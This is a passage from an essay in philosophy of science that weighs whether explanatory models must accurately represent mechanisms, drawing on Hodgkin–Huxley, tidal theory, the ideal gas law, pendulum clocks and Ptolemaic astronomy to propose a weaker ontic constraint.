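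Stronger evidence came when patch clamping allowed physiologists to record from single channels. In 1980 Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher reported that the current through single sodium channels in rat muscle cells rose and fell in steps at random times. The sum of several hundred such records looked like the current through a whole cell. They didn't need to know the channels' structure to show this. The single-channel records mattered because the whole-cell equation fits equally well whether 24 per cent of channels are fully open or every channel is 24 per cent open.

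Levy's defence also fits how scientists have used the model. In 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens adapted it to the neurons of gastropods (snails and slugs) by adding a second potassium current, and other researchers have adapted it to many other kinds of cell. They could extend the model without first working out the structure of each new channel.

Quoting Hodgkin and Huxley can't settle the matter, because their paper offers support to both Craver and Levy. Craver can cite their description of the equations as "an empirical description" of the changes in permeability, but they went on to say that such changes are "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena, which supports Levy. Hopper and Brown (2025), in *The Independence Principle*, still call the Hodgkin-Huxley model an "empirical model of impressive predictive power", but a model can be both empirical in origin and explanatory.

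An obvious way to reconcile Craver and Levy is to say that they are explaining different phenomena. Levy doubts that this helps, because anyone can rescue a weak model by announcing afterwards that it was meant to explain something else. That worry is fair, but we can guard against such rescues by requiring that the model's answer to the new question could have turned out false. The discrete gating picture meets this requirement, since channels might have opened by degrees, or each might have triggered the next. So the model, together with that picture, explains how the currents of a spike arise from many small gates. In 1952 the evidence for the picture was still thin, and Craver is right that nobody could then explain how a gate works.

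### How much detail does a model owe?

Critics have charged mechanists with believing that the best explanation of an action potential would describe every atom in the axon. This would seem to follow if opening a black box always deepens an explanation. Craver gave the critics some grounds by placing models on a spectrum that runs from the phenomenal model, through the sketch, to a description of the mechanism in full detail. Levy likewise sees a bias towards the concrete in the mechanists' work. They usually illustrate their views with clocks, mousetraps and drink machines, whose few distinct parts push and block each other, and they pay less attention to crowds of similar things whose effects add up.

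Craver rejects the charge. In correspondence reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate pragmatic reasons for leaving details out. This does not quite answer the objection, because it still treats the complete explanation as the ideal and every omission as a concession to human limits. Levy claims that leaving out the structure of the channels made the explanation of the whole cell *better*.

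In 2020, Craver and Kaplan gave the stronger answer that only relevant details count. To identify these, they state the phenomenon as a contrast, such as the potassium conductance rising to 8.6 instead of staying at 0.37. A complete explanation would then include everything that makes a difference to this contrast and nothing else. It would include the voltage and the gates that respond to it, but not the squid's diet, so long as changing the diet would leave the conductance the same. Other things being equal, adding relevant details improves an explanation, but adding irrelevant ones does not.

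This limits how much of the axon a model must cover, but it is less clear how fine the detail must be. The channel makes a difference to the conductance, and so do its charged protein segments, which shift when the voltage changes and are made of atoms. Craver and Kaplan can reply that most of the atomic detail is irrelevant, since biochemists can often swap one amino acid for another without changing the voltage at which a channel opens. But other swaps do change it, so some facts about atoms are relevant, and by Craver and Kaplan's standard a model that includes them is better than one that doesn't.

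Levy and Bechtel defended abstraction more directly in 2013. They argued that scientists can sometimes explain what a system does by the pattern of connections among its parts, with hardly any information about the parts themselves. One such pattern, common in gene regulation networks, is the feed-forward loop. A signal activates protein X. X switches on the gene for protein Y, and another gene, Z, comes on only when X and Y are both present. Suppose Y takes twenty minutes to build up. A five-minute signal then has no effect on Z, because X stops working before there is enough Y, but an hour-long signal switches Z on after twenty minutes. The loop therefore filters out brief signals, and it would do so in any cell and with any proteins that had these connections and a similar delay.

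Naming the proteins would make this explanation more specific but hide the fact that their identity doesn't matter. An explanation that includes fewer features applies to more systems, so in one respect it is a stronger claim about the world. The claim can also be false, since the filter would not work if Z came on with X alone.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini went further in 2016 and argued that every adequate mechanistic explanation is abstract, even an ideally complete one. Scientists mostly explain general phenomena, such as the action potential in squid axons, and no two axons are alike in every detail. To explain what they all do, scientists must identify the components, causal powers and organisation that the axons share. On this view, a biologist who leaves out the exact number of ion channels in one squid's axon is accurately representing what the phenomenon depends on, not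 just simplifying for her readers.

Craver and Kaplan can agree with nearly all of this, because their own standard requires a model to omit any factor that makes no difference to the contrast. Whether the Hodgkin–Huxley model wrongly or rightly omits channel structure then depends on the question. The structure matters a great deal for explaining why the conductance rises when the voltage does, but to explain how thousands of gates produce one smooth current, it matters only that the gates are separate, independent and sensitive to voltage.

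### Bad models that pass the tests

Saying that a model should include what is relevant, at the right level of detail, helps only if there is a way to tell. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not provided one. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. In the textbook account, the arriving molecules open channels in the membrane, sodium enters, the change in voltage opens further channels along the cell, calcium enters at the far end, and small sacs of neurotransmitter empty their contents outside. She then constructs three rivals, all of them true:

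- Neurotransmitter makes the membrane vibrate slightly as it binds. The vibration affects nothing else, but calcium always enters afterwards, so a model can go from binding to vibration to calcium to release.
- Another model divides the neuron into four large chunks. A change in the first quarter changes the second, which changes the third, which changes the fourth, which releases neurotransmitter.
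- A further model follows every atom in the cell.

Each describes organised parts that change in regular ways and lead from the input to the output, but none looks like a good explanation. Mechanists want to exclude the vibrating membrane because it does not cause the release, the quarter-neurons because they are not natural parts, and the atoms because they are at the wrong level. Franklin-Hall asks what justifies these exclusions.

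Mechanists have the least difficulty with causes. Some say that causes are "activities" such as binding and pushing, and that nothing general distinguishes an activity from a mere correlation. Franklin-Hall objects that this gives the standard no content, because their only argument against the vibration model is that competent scientists do not talk that way. Craver instead borrows Woodward's account, on which a cause is something one could manipulate to change its effect. If someone damped the vibration and changed nothing else, the neuron would still release its neurotransmitter, so the vibration is not a cause. Franklin-Hall accepts this as perfectly reasonable, but adds that mechanists who borrow their account of causation must contribute something elsewhere. This objection is about who deserves the credit and does not make the constraint less usable.

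The quarter-neurons are more troublesome. They satisfy both clauses of the mapping requirement, because the variables stand for real pieces of the cell and each piece affects the next. They also pass Craver's tests for real components, since scientists can detect their properties with different instruments and manipulate them to change other things, and they exist in healthy cells. Craver further requires a component to have a stable cluster of properties. The quarters meet this requirement if it means only *some* stability. If it means the greatest possible stability, only the basic particles of physics qualify. Proteins, for example, would fail because they lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. Franklin-Hall tries an intermediate standard, that a part's relevant properties must be at least as stable as the behaviour it helps to produce, and finds that the quarters meet that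 too.

Craver's main test for whether a part is a component is mutual manipulability: changing the part can change what the whole does, and activating the whole can change what the part does. This test excludes the engraving on a watch case from the timekeeping mechanism, but it doesn't exclude a quarter of a neuron, since damaging the quarter can stop neurotransmitter release and stimulating the neuron changes the quarter's state. Mechanists could instead count whatever parts scientists in the field accept, but Franklin-Hall compares this to defining species as whatever taxonomists call species.

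Her argument shows that the mapping requirement alone cannot separate good models from bad ones. It is less clear that mechanists need a general theory of natural parts to do so. The quarter-neuron model correctly predicts whether cutting the axon halfway along would prevent release, so it is not a bad model for that purpose. But it cannot predict what a poison that blocks sodium channels would do, because it contains no variable for sodium or for channels. One could add the state of the channels to the description of each quarter, but then the channels would provide the explanation.

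The atomic model is the hardest to exclude because in principle it can answer the question about the poison and every other question about the cell. Many mechanists would reject it because they think a model should describe the components one level below the phenomenon. Franklin-Hall replies that we cannot say what lies one level down until we know which parts are components. Mechanists also hold that looking inside the neuron improves an explanation, so they need to say why looking inside the channel would not improve it further. Someone who thinks that physics gives the best explanation of everything can say that biologists stop at a higher level only because human minds are limited.

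Craver's demand that a model include *only* what is relevant gives a partial answer. A complete list of atomic movements contains the facts about the sodium channels, but it doesn't distinguish them from billions of others that could have been different without affecting the release. To explain why the poisoned neuron does not fire, a biologist would still have to find the few differences that matter, and she could then report them without the rest.

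## Can false models explain?

Besides leaving details out, most scientific models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false. Physiologists often assume, for example, that an axon is a perfect cylinder, that the concentration of ions is the same everywhere, and that the membrane obeys Ohm's law exactly. Such idealisations are awkward for any view on which a good explanation has to match the world. In some models, even the thing that is supposed to produce the phenomenon does not exist. Bokulich calls these models fictional and argues that scientists can still explain with them.

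### Three candidates for the constraint

Bokulich, who accepts that explanations need some ontic constraint, considers three candidates:

1. Only entities and processes in the world can explain.
2. Only accurate representations of those entities and processes can explain.
3. Only representations that give factive understanding can explain, whether they are accurate, idealised or fictional.

The first is the strong ontic view, which she rejects. The second, which she calls the standard view, is a weakened ontic view because it allows explanations to be representations but requires them to be accurate. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement is one version, and Strevens wrote in 2008 that no causal account of explanation "allows nonveridical models to explain".

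Bokulich argues that the second candidate also fails as a general rule, because every model is inaccurate to some degree and scientists often use models to explain things. Defenders of the standard view answer that only some parts of a model do the explaining, and that those parts are accurate. Bokulich replies that whether we can divide models this way depends on what scientific models are like. She therefore looks for successful explanations in which a fiction takes the place of the cause.

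She chooses the third candidate, which allows a model to be wrong about what exists as long as scientists can use it to correctly infer how the phenomenon would differ under other conditions.

Bokulich concedes that the standard view is reasonable when scientists are trying to find out what exists. When biologists were asking whether the Golgi apparatus was a real part of the cell, a drawing that included it could be right only if the structure was there. But she thinks that in many explanations, scientists already know what a system contains and want to understand how its parts combine to produce some complicated behaviour.

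### Tides and vortices

Bokulich's main example is the explanation of the tides. It starts from Newton's law of gravitation, on which the Moon attracts each kilogram of the Earth with a force of *GM*/*d*². Here *G* is a constant, *M* is the Moon's mass and *d* is its distance. The Moon pulls hardest on the ocean that faces it, less hard on the Earth's centre, and least hard on the ocean on the far side. The differences between these pulls raise the tides. If *r* is the Earth's radius, the pull on the near side exceeds the pull on the centre by

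*GM*/(*d* − *r*)² − *GM*/*d*² ≈ 2*GMr*/*d*³

and the pull on the far side falls short by almost the same amount. The water therefore bulges on both sides. As the Earth turns, many coasts pass through both bulges in about 24 hours and 50 minutes, the time the Moon takes to return overhead.

The tidal effect is thus proportional to mass divided by the cube of distance. The Sun has about 27.1 million times the Moon's mass and is about 389 times as far away.

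| | Varies as | Sun's effect divided by Moon's |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull on the Earth | *M*/*d*² | 27,100,000 / 389² ≈ 179 |
| Tidal effect | *M*/*d*³ | 27,100,000 / 389³ ≈ 0.46 |

The Sun pulls on the Earth far harder than the Moon does but has less than half the Moon's effect on the tides. Several correct inferences follow. At new and full moon the two bodies line up and their effects add to 1.46 times the Moon's alone, producing the large "spring" tides. At the half moons they pull at right angles and their effects partly cancel, leaving 0.54 times the Moon's alone and producing the small "neap" tides. The Moon's distance also varies between roughly 363,000 and 405,000 kilometres, so its tidal effect is about 39 per cent stronger at its nearest than at its farthest.

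We can also work out what would happen in cases that never arise. If the Moon were twice as far away, its tidal effect would fall to an eighth, and the Sun's would be about 3.7 times as large. High tides would then follow the Sun and come about every 12 hours instead of every 12 hours and 25 minutes.

Real coasts are more complicated. Much of the Gulf of Mexico has only one high tide a day, and according to a textbook that Bokulich quotes, nearly 400 factors affect the tides. Oceanographers add the depth of the water and the shape of the coast to the model, but they represent these in Newtonian terms too.

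According to general relativity, however, there is no gravitational force. Mass curves spacetime, and the oceans follow the straightest paths available through it. Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* and found no article on the tides that mentions general relativity. If the second candidate is right, oceanographers have never explained the tides, and perhaps nobody can until physicists have a quantum theory of gravity. Bokulich finds this absurd, because oceanographers are asking how gravity combines with other factors to move the water, not what gravity is. She calls the Newtonian force a "credentialed" fiction because physicists have checked it against general relativity and shown that it is a good approximation for slow-moving matter in weak gravitational fields, which includes the oceans.

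The example refutes the second candidate if that candidate requires every cause named in a model to exist, but it doesn't show that the model is entirely false. In general relativity, too, matter on the near and far sides of the Earth tends to drift apart as the Earth falls freely around its common centre of mass with the Moon. In weak fields, this tendency also varies as the Moon's mass divided by the cube of its distance. So the tides depend on the Moon's mass and distance as the formula describes, and the model is wrong only about what connects the Moon to the tides.

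The philosopher Jessica Wilson argues that Newtonian forces exist, though not at the most fundamental level, so she denies that the Newtonian model is wrong about them. Bokulich answers that a thing's usefulness in explanations does not show that it exists, and compares gravitational force with light rays, which she also regards as fictions. We do not have to settle this to use the example, because the inferences about spring tides and a more distant Moon are correct either way.

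Bokulich's historical example is James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether, from 1861–62. Maxwell represented electromagnetic phenomena by spinning vortices in a medium, with small "idle wheels" between them, and called the vortices imaginary. By reasoning with this model, he found that electromagnetic waves would travel at the speed of light and concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. She takes this to show that a fiction can lead to genuine understanding. The example is weaker than the tides, because a model can help someone discover a truth without explaining it. Maxwell derived the same speed in 1865 without the vortices, so it is hard to say that the vortices were ever the reason light travels as it does.

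### What makes no difference

Strevens accepts idealised models but still requires accuracy about causes. He divides such a model's content into two parts. One describes the difference-makers, the factors that affect whether the phenomenon occurs. The other is false but marks factors that make no difference.

The ideal gas law is a convenient example. Physicists can derive it by assuming that the molecules of a gas do not interact. They begin with the partition function, a sum over all the states the gas could be in, weighted by energy:

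*Z* = Σ e^(−*E*/*kT*)

Here *E* is the energy of a state, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the *N* molecules do not interact, each can be anywhere in the volume *V*, and the sum becomes a product, *Z* = *V*ᴺ*f*(*T*)ᴺ, where *f* depends only on temperature. The pressure is *kT* times the rate at which ln *Z* changes with volume. That rate is *N*/*V*, so *P* = *NkT*/*V*, or *PV* = *NkT*.

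Real molecules attract and repel each other. In Strevens's view, setting these interactions to zero is a vivid way to say that they do not matter to the behaviour the law describes.

In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Collin Rice objects that idealised models do not divide into accurate and inaccurate parts. Their assumptions jointly distort most features of the system, and scientists accept this because it lets them use mathematical techniques that give the information they want. The gas derivation partly supports him, because without the false assumption the partition function would not reduce to a product and the rest of the calculation could not go ahead.

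But physicists can check the conclusion in another way. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, point to the virial equation, which includes the interactions:

*PV*/*NkT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

The term with *B* corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with *C* for triplets, and so on. When the volume is large, these terms almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, *B*/*V* is about −0.005, so the interactions lower the pressure by only half a per cent. If we squeeze the gas into a twentieth of that volume, the term grows to about −0.1, and the interactions that the idealisation marks as irrelevant now matter. So Rice may be right that we cannot take the false assumption out of the original derivation, but Strevens can still say that the idealisation succeeds only where what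 it marks as irrelevant is irrelevant.

The tides are a harder case for Strevens, because gravity is their main cause and the Newtonian model misdescribes it. He classes such cases as "understanding with" a theory, which is the ability to construct explanations that would be correct if the theory were true. Bokulich replies that this is too pessimistic, since oceanographers understand the real oceans and not just those of an imaginary Newtonian world. Strevens could give a better answer with his own method. Whether gravity is a force or the curvature of spacetime makes almost no difference to the height of the tides, as long as its effect varies with mass and distance in the right way. The mention of a force would then belong to the part of the model that does not explain.

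### True information from a false model

Craver replied to Bokulich in *Idealization and the Ontic Conception* (2019), but he had taken a different approach in his 2014 defence of the ontic view. There he wrote that a model can convey true information about an explanation without being a true representation of it. The assumption that axons are cylindrical is false, but it lets physiologists see things about the flow of ions that they would otherwise miss.

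A diagram of an underground railway illustrates the distinction. It falsely shows the lines as straight and the stations as evenly spaced, yet passengers can learn from it where to change trains. For Craver, it is puzzling how a false model could explain only if we think that models are explanations. If the explanation is the mechanism, scientists may use any tool that helps them describe it. He concludes that idealisation is a problem for theories of reference, which study how representations can be about things, rather than for theories of explanation.

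Bokulich objects that Craver cannot easily set the problem aside, because once he offers standards for good explanatory texts, he has to say how an idealised text can meet them. The demand is fair, since Craver himself holds that a text conveys explanatory information only when it describes the ontic explanation. The Newtonian model describes a force that does not exist, yet it conveys a great deal about why spring tides are high. Craver therefore has to accept that a model can count as describing the causes of the tides when it gets their effects right but their nature wrong. If he does, he and Bokulich will agree about what the oceanographers know and disagree mainly about whether to call the model an explanation.

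### Understanding or convenience

Sullivan and Khalifa think that the false parts of a model only make calculations easier or draw attention to certain features. Many philosophers, including Bokulich, hold instead that some falsehoods are valuable because they help us to understand. Sullivan and Khalifa support their view with a three-part test, which the ideal gas passes. The idealisation must be convenient, scientists must be able to reach the same truths without it, and it must yield those truths only where it approximates the more accurate account.

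Sullivan and Khalifa use a deliberately silly case to answer the objection that a falsehood has value if people would never have noticed the truth without it. In their example, people can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by believing that gas molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but it would be strange to credit it with any value as knowledge. They suggest that sound reasoning from approximately true premises has that value instead.

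They also apply the test to one of Bokulich's favourite cases, a billiard table shaped like a stadium. A ball on such a table usually bounces chaotically, but a few exact shots make it repeat a closed path, such as a bow tie or a rectangle. A quantum particle in an enclosure of the same shape has no path, because it cannot have a definite position and a definite momentum at once. Yet in many of its states, the probability of finding it is concentrated along a few of the closed paths a ball would follow. Physicists call this "scarring" and explain it using these fictional paths.

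Bokulich claims that this explanation lets physicists answer what-if questions that they cannot answer with quantum mechanics alone. Sullivan and Khalifa object that she never names such a question. Physicists can solve the quantum equations numerically for one shape, change the shape and solve them again. They have also derived the scars from quantum mechanics without assuming that the paths exist. Sullivan and Khalifa think people prefer the classical version because it is more "legible", meaning that the model itself is easier to understand, and mistake this for a better understanding of the phenomenon.

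That is probably too hasty. A physicist with only a table of numerical results might know what happens for each shape without seeing what the results have in common. If she also knew that the scars follow a ball's closed paths, she could estimate where they would move if someone shifted a wall. But this is a truth about how the scars depend on the shape of the enclosure, and she can know it without believing that the particle follows a path. Sullivan and Khalifa can therefore accept that she understands more while denying that any falsehood is part of what she understands. They allow that scientists may need a legible model to understand anything, and claim only that nobody has shown that its false parts have value as knowledge.

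Another of their examples shows why a plausible fiction still needs evidence. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of agent on a grid and let any agent move to the nearest free square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, though no agent preferred segregation. The model leaves out the laws that once enforced segregation in Baltimore and the cost of moving for real people. Schelling's grid is a how-possibly model, and the claim that segregation *could* arise from mild preferences is true. Researchers had to survey real residents to learn whether such preferences contribute to segregation in actual cities, and they found that the preferences do contribute.

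### Minimal models

In all these replies, a false model succeeds because it is accurate about something that matters. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, deny that such accuracy is always what makes a model explanatory. They hold that their "minimal models", which are extremely simple, do not explain by having relevant features in common with real systems.

One false model of a fluid places particles on a grid of hexagons, where each can move in only six directions. At every step a particle moves one place, and particles that collide head-on turn by 60 degrees. Nothing in water looks like this, yet with thousands of particles and some averaging, the pattern of flow closely resembles that of a real fluid.

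Another example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of why many species have about equal numbers of males and females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so in a population of 20 males and 80 females the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until the numbers are even. The model assumes that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. If a son took twice as much, the population would settle at two females for every male.

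The model fluid shares three features with real fluids. Its particles affect only their neighbours, it conserves particles and momentum, and it has no preferred direction at large scales. But Batterman and Rice think that listing these features explains little until we know why real fluids have them and why their other features are irrelevant. To explain this, they use renormalisation, a method of repeatedly removing detail. For example, physicists may take a grid of particles that each point up or down and replace every block of four with one particle that points the way most of them did. If different systems end up in the same state after many such steps, the details that distinguished them do not affect their large-scale behaviour.

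In *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Povich (2016) replies that renormalisation shows *that* the details are irrelevant, but not why. It also does not explain why water has no preferred direction while some liquid crystals do. To explain that, we have to look at the molecules of the liquid crystals, which are often rod-shaped and tend to line up.

He also doubts that we need answers to all of Batterman and Rice's questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. We can explain this without knowing why colour has no effect on rolling, or why such different things are all round. If explanations could never cite facts that themselves need explaining, we would have hardly any explanations.

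Povich's argument works best if the question is why a given fluid flows as it does. Batterman and Rice are more interested in why very different systems behave alike. Part of the answer is that the differences between the systems do not matter to that behaviour. But this is also a claim about what the behaviour depends on, and the explanation would fail if the claim were false. Renormalisation gives physicists good evidence that it is true.

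### Dependence without a full inventory

Povich bases his "generalized ontic conception" on this idea of dependence (Povich 2017, *Model and World*). On this view, a model explains a phenomenon if and only if it provides approximately true information about the things in the world on which the phenomenon depends. The dependence need not be causal. For example, the flow of a liquid crystal depends on the shape of its molecules, but Povich does not think that the parts of a liquid cause what the whole liquid does. A pattern of true conditionals is not enough for dependence, because we can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow although the height does not depend on the shadow.

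He also drops the mapping requirement, because someone can give information about a mechanism by saying what it is *not* like. For example, saying that stress does not cause a certain ulcer rules out one possible history of the ulcer without representing any part of the mechanism that produced it.

This makes it easy to explain something a little. Povich accepts, for instance, that we learn something about the cause of a storm when we learn that the same cause makes the barometer fall, though he admits that this information is very limited. He also raises the difficulty that what counts as information depends on what someone already knows, so the same statement may inform a student but not her teacher. He suggests judging scientific explanations against everything scientists currently know. An ontic conception thus refers to the state of human knowledge, at least when used to judge how much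 a model contributes.

All these philosophers require an explanation to provide truths about what the phenomenon depends on, or about what makes no difference to it. They also allow scientists to learn such truths from a model that contains things that do not exist. Strevens is the most reluctant, because he counts an explanation as correct only if its claims are true. Even he does not require everything in the model to be real, since he allows a model of a gas to contain molecules that do not interact, and real gases have no such molecules.

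This is why gravitational force is acceptable in an explanation of the tides, while Jon's black holes are not acceptable in one of the action potential. Jon could improve his lecture by saying that the black holes open when the voltage rises and let sodium into the cell. His students could then work out that the pulse shrinks when there is less sodium outside the cell. But they still would not know why a drug that binds to a protein in the membrane can stop the pulse altogether. To explain that, Jon would have to replace the black holes with channels.

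## The weaker ontic constraint stated and tested

Oceanographers can explain the tides with a gravitational force that general relativity does without, but Jon cannot explain the action potential with black holes. A weaker ontic constraint has to deliver both verdicts. The following version combines ideas from several philosophers and is not any one philosopher's formula:

> A model explains a phenomenon, relative to a question, only if the features of the model that answer the question correspond to dependencies in the system. This correspondence must hold over the range of changes and to the accuracy that the question requires.

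### A clock that runs slow

A pendulum clock that keeps good time in winter may lose ten seconds a day in summer. The time its pendulum takes to swing there and back is approximately

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

where *L* is the pendulum's length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A steel rod one metre long grows by about 0.24 millimetres when it warms by 20 degrees Celsius. Each swing then takes about 0.012 per cent longer, which adds up to ten seconds a day.

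The constraint is relative to a question because a model can answer one question and not another. The formula helps to explain why the clock loses time in summer, but not why longer pendulums swing more slowly, which it simply states. To explain that, we could add that gravity accelerates a bob equally at a given angle whatever the length of the rod, but a bob on a longer rod has farther to travel. Nguyen (2020), in *Do fictions explain?*, similarly separates why something happens from why the dependency that explains it holds. He thinks the Newtonian model accurately explains why the tidal range varies over the month, because the range does depend on the positions of the Sun and the Moon. It is much less clear that the model can explain why this dependency holds. The model misdescribes what connects the Moon to the oceans if we read its force literally, and if we take the force to stand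 for whatever does connect them, the model becomes accurate but is no longer a fiction.

Only the features of a model that answer the question have to correspond to something in the real system. The pendulum formula falsely treats the bob as a point and the rod as weightless, but the answer about the lost seconds depends on how the period varies with length, which the formula describes correctly. If an answer also implies that something makes no difference, that must be true too. For example, the formula leaves out the bob's weight, which implies that the weight doesn't affect the period.

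Woodward, in *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, treats a dependency as a fact about what would happen if someone intervened on one factor. We can use the formula to calculate the rod's length from the period, but pushing the pendulum back and forth faster by hand would not shrink the rod, so the length does not depend on the period. Woodward adds that the model must have roughly the right values for the factors it cites. If the clockmaker used invar, an alloy that barely expands, the formula is still correct, but a lengthening rod does not explain the lost time. Like Povich, the constraint's defender can also allow non-causal dependencies, such as the dependence of a liquid crystal's flow on the shape of its molecules.

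The last clause concerns range and accuracy. Let *f*(*x*) be the value that the model gives for the phenomenon when some factor has the value *x*, and let *F*(*x*) be the value the phenomenon would really have if someone set that factor to *x*. The constraint then requires that

|*f*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x* in *R*

where the question determines the range *R* and the tolerance ε. According to the formula, the width of the swing makes no difference to the period. When the pendulum swings 3 degrees to each side, the real period is only 0.017 per cent longer than the formula gives, but at 60 degrees it is about 7 per cent longer. An error of 0.017 per cent is harmless if we want to know why a two-metre pendulum is slower than a one-metre pendulum. It is not harmless if we are looking for ten seconds a day. A clock whose swing widened from 2 degrees to 3 would lose about eight seconds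 a day, and someone who relied on the formula would never suspect the cause.

The words "only if" make the constraint a necessary condition. A model may meet it and still be too complicated for anyone to follow, or too narrow to be of much interest.

A mechanistic explanation must also locate the dependencies among the system's parts and activities. The formula alone does not do this for the clock, because it leaves out how a slow pendulum makes the hands slow. We have to add that the pendulum rocks a small lever, the lever lets a toothed wheel advance by one tooth per full swing, and the wheel controls the gears that turn the hands.

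### What the constraint gives up

Someone who accepts this constraint can reject four claims that ontic views either make or have seemed to make:

- Mechanisms are explanations. The constraint applies to models, and we need not call the warm rod an explanation.
- Ontic constraints outrank all others. A model that gets the relevant dependencies wrong does not explain, however elegant it is, but among the models that get them right, generality and intelligibility can decide which is best.
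- Every element of a model must map onto the mechanism. Hochstein points out that scientists may need several models to explain one mechanism, each of which distorts something different. The constraint then applies to what they take from each model.
- A model always owes us more detail. It owes only what the question requires.

### Electrons, willow bark and ontology

Woodward goes further than tolerating idealisations. He holds that a successful explanation must get the dependencies roughly right but does not generally need a correct ontology (an account of what kinds of things there are).

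J. J. Thomson, who is usually credited with discovering the electron, wrongly thought of electrons as classical particles spread evenly through the atom like plums in a pudding. But he could deflect them with electric and magnetic fields, and he correctly concluded from the results that they have negative charge. Physicists have since changed their minds several times about what an electron is, but the values they assign to its charge and mass have changed little.

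Quantum mechanics has two standard versions that seem to describe different worlds. In the Schrödinger picture, the state of a system changes over time while the operators that represent measurable quantities stay fixed. In the Heisenberg picture, the state stays fixed and the operators change. Both predict the same relationship between a particle's mass and its chance of passing through a barrier. Woodward concludes that neither ontology contributes to explanation, so physicists can explain things without first choosing between them.

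Part of his argument is that claims about fundamental ontology tend to be less secure than claims about dependencies, and that nearly every known theory is probably just a good approximation within some domain. If explanation required the right ontology, we could rarely be confident that anybody had explained anything, yet scientists plainly think they often have.

Woodward holds that theories make true or false claims about what would happen under various changes, and that these include changes to things nobody can see. His view may sound like instrumentalism, but instrumentalists treat theories as devices for predicting observations and would reject both points.

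Woodward is right about physics, but mechanistic explanation needs more ontology than his examples suggest. He mentions that the ancient Greeks knew willow bark relieves pain but didn't know what substance in it was responsible. They could therefore explain why a patient's headache went away, but not how the bark worked, because that is a question about parts. To answer it, we need to know about a substance in the bark and an enzyme in the body, but not what the electrons in the enzyme ultimately are. So the question also determines how much ontology a model has to get right.

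Thomson's errors were harmless because he had a beam that he could bend, so he could test his claims about its charge whether or not his plum pudding model of the atom was right. That reason does not apply to Jon, who has nothing in the cell that he can alter and call a black hole. If he began to use "black hole" for whatever lets sodium through the membrane, he could make some true claims with the term, but only because he would then be talking about channels.

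### Five models under three standards

The table compares the weaker constraint with the mapping requirement and Bokulich's third candidate, on which only representations that give factive understanding can explain. Kaplan and Craver proposed the mapping requirement for neuroscience, so applying it to light, tides and planets extends it somewhat beyond its original scope.

| Model | Question | Mapping requirement | Factive understanding | Weaker constraint |
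|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | How do ion currents produce the spike? | Contested | Passes | Passes |
| Snell's law | Why does light bend when it enters water? | Fails | Contested | Fails |
| Tidal force model | Why are spring tides higher than neap tides? | Contested | Passes | Passes |
| Black-hole lecture | What produces the action potential? | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ptolemy's astronomy | Why does Mars sometimes move backwards across the sky? | Fails | Contested | Fails |

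The Hodgkin–Huxley equations' entry in the table is contested because their currents map onto the axon, but the variables *n*, *m* and *h* had no plausible mapping in 1952. Whether the model meets the mapping requirement therefore depends on how strictly the requirement is read. The model meets the weaker constraint because the question is about the currents. It would fail if we asked how the membrane changes its conductance. The tidal model's entry depends on whether a Newtonian force counts as something in the world, which Bokulich denies and Jessica Wilson affirms.

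Snell's law would do better if the question were why a beam is travelling at 32 degrees in the water rather than 22. The answer is that it arrived at 45 degrees rather than 30, which is a real dependency. But if we ask why light bends at all, the law only describes the bending. The verdict under factive understanding is contested because the law supports many correct inferences about light, though Bokulich could reply that these do not amount to understanding why it bends.

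Ptolemy's model, the most instructive of the five, places the Earth at rest and has each planet move on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. In the model, Mars seems to go backwards when it is on the inner side of its epicycle. Astronomers could use the model to predict these reversals fairly well. In fact, Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it. If the Earth stopped in its orbit, the reversals would stop, but Ptolemy's model produces them with the Earth at rest. The model is wrong about what the reversals depend on, so it fails the weaker constraint despite its predictions.

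It is harder to say how Bokulich's standard excludes Ptolemy. In *Distinguishing Explanatory from Nonexplanatory Fictions*, Bokulich (2012) argues that her account can distinguish a fiction that scientists regard as explanatory from one that they do not. Her example of an explanatory fiction comes from research on quantum dots, pieces of semiconductor that confine electrons to a tiny flat area. A dot's ability to conduct electricity rises and falls in a series of peaks, and physicists explain the pattern by the paths that classical particles would follow inside the dot, though electrons follow no such paths.

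Schindler (2014), in *Explanatory fictions*, finds her account unworkable. One of his concerns is that she adopts Woodward's idea that explanations answer what-if questions but drops his notion of an intervention. This matters for Ptolemy's model, which correctly answers where Mars would be if the date were different, even though nobody can intervene on the date. Without a restriction like Woodward's, any accurate timetable would seem to give factive understanding.

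Bokulich can still reply that physicists have checked the quantum dot's fictional paths against quantum mechanics, and that Ptolemy's epicycles have no comparable support. This is a good reply, but the epicycles do have some support. Ptolemy made the epicycle of Mars about 0.66 times the size of its larger circle, which is also roughly the ratio of the Earth's orbit to Mars's. His epicycle is in effect the Earth's motion, transferred to Mars. We could therefore reinterpret it as standing for the Earth's orbit, and the model would then pass all three standards. But, as Nguyen's point about reinterpreted fictions suggests, we would then be giving Copernicus's explanation rather than Ptolemy's.

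### Is it a truism that explanations should be accurate?

Wright and Van Eck think an ontic constraint amounts to very little. Everyone prefers an explanation that represents the phenomenon correctly to an otherwise identical one that doesn't. They regard this as a variant of the platitude that whether a statement is true depends partly on the world. Abel Peña and Wright, introducing a special issue of *Philosophical Problems in Science* (2023), suggest that "alethic" ("having to do with truth") would be a better name for such norms than "ontic".

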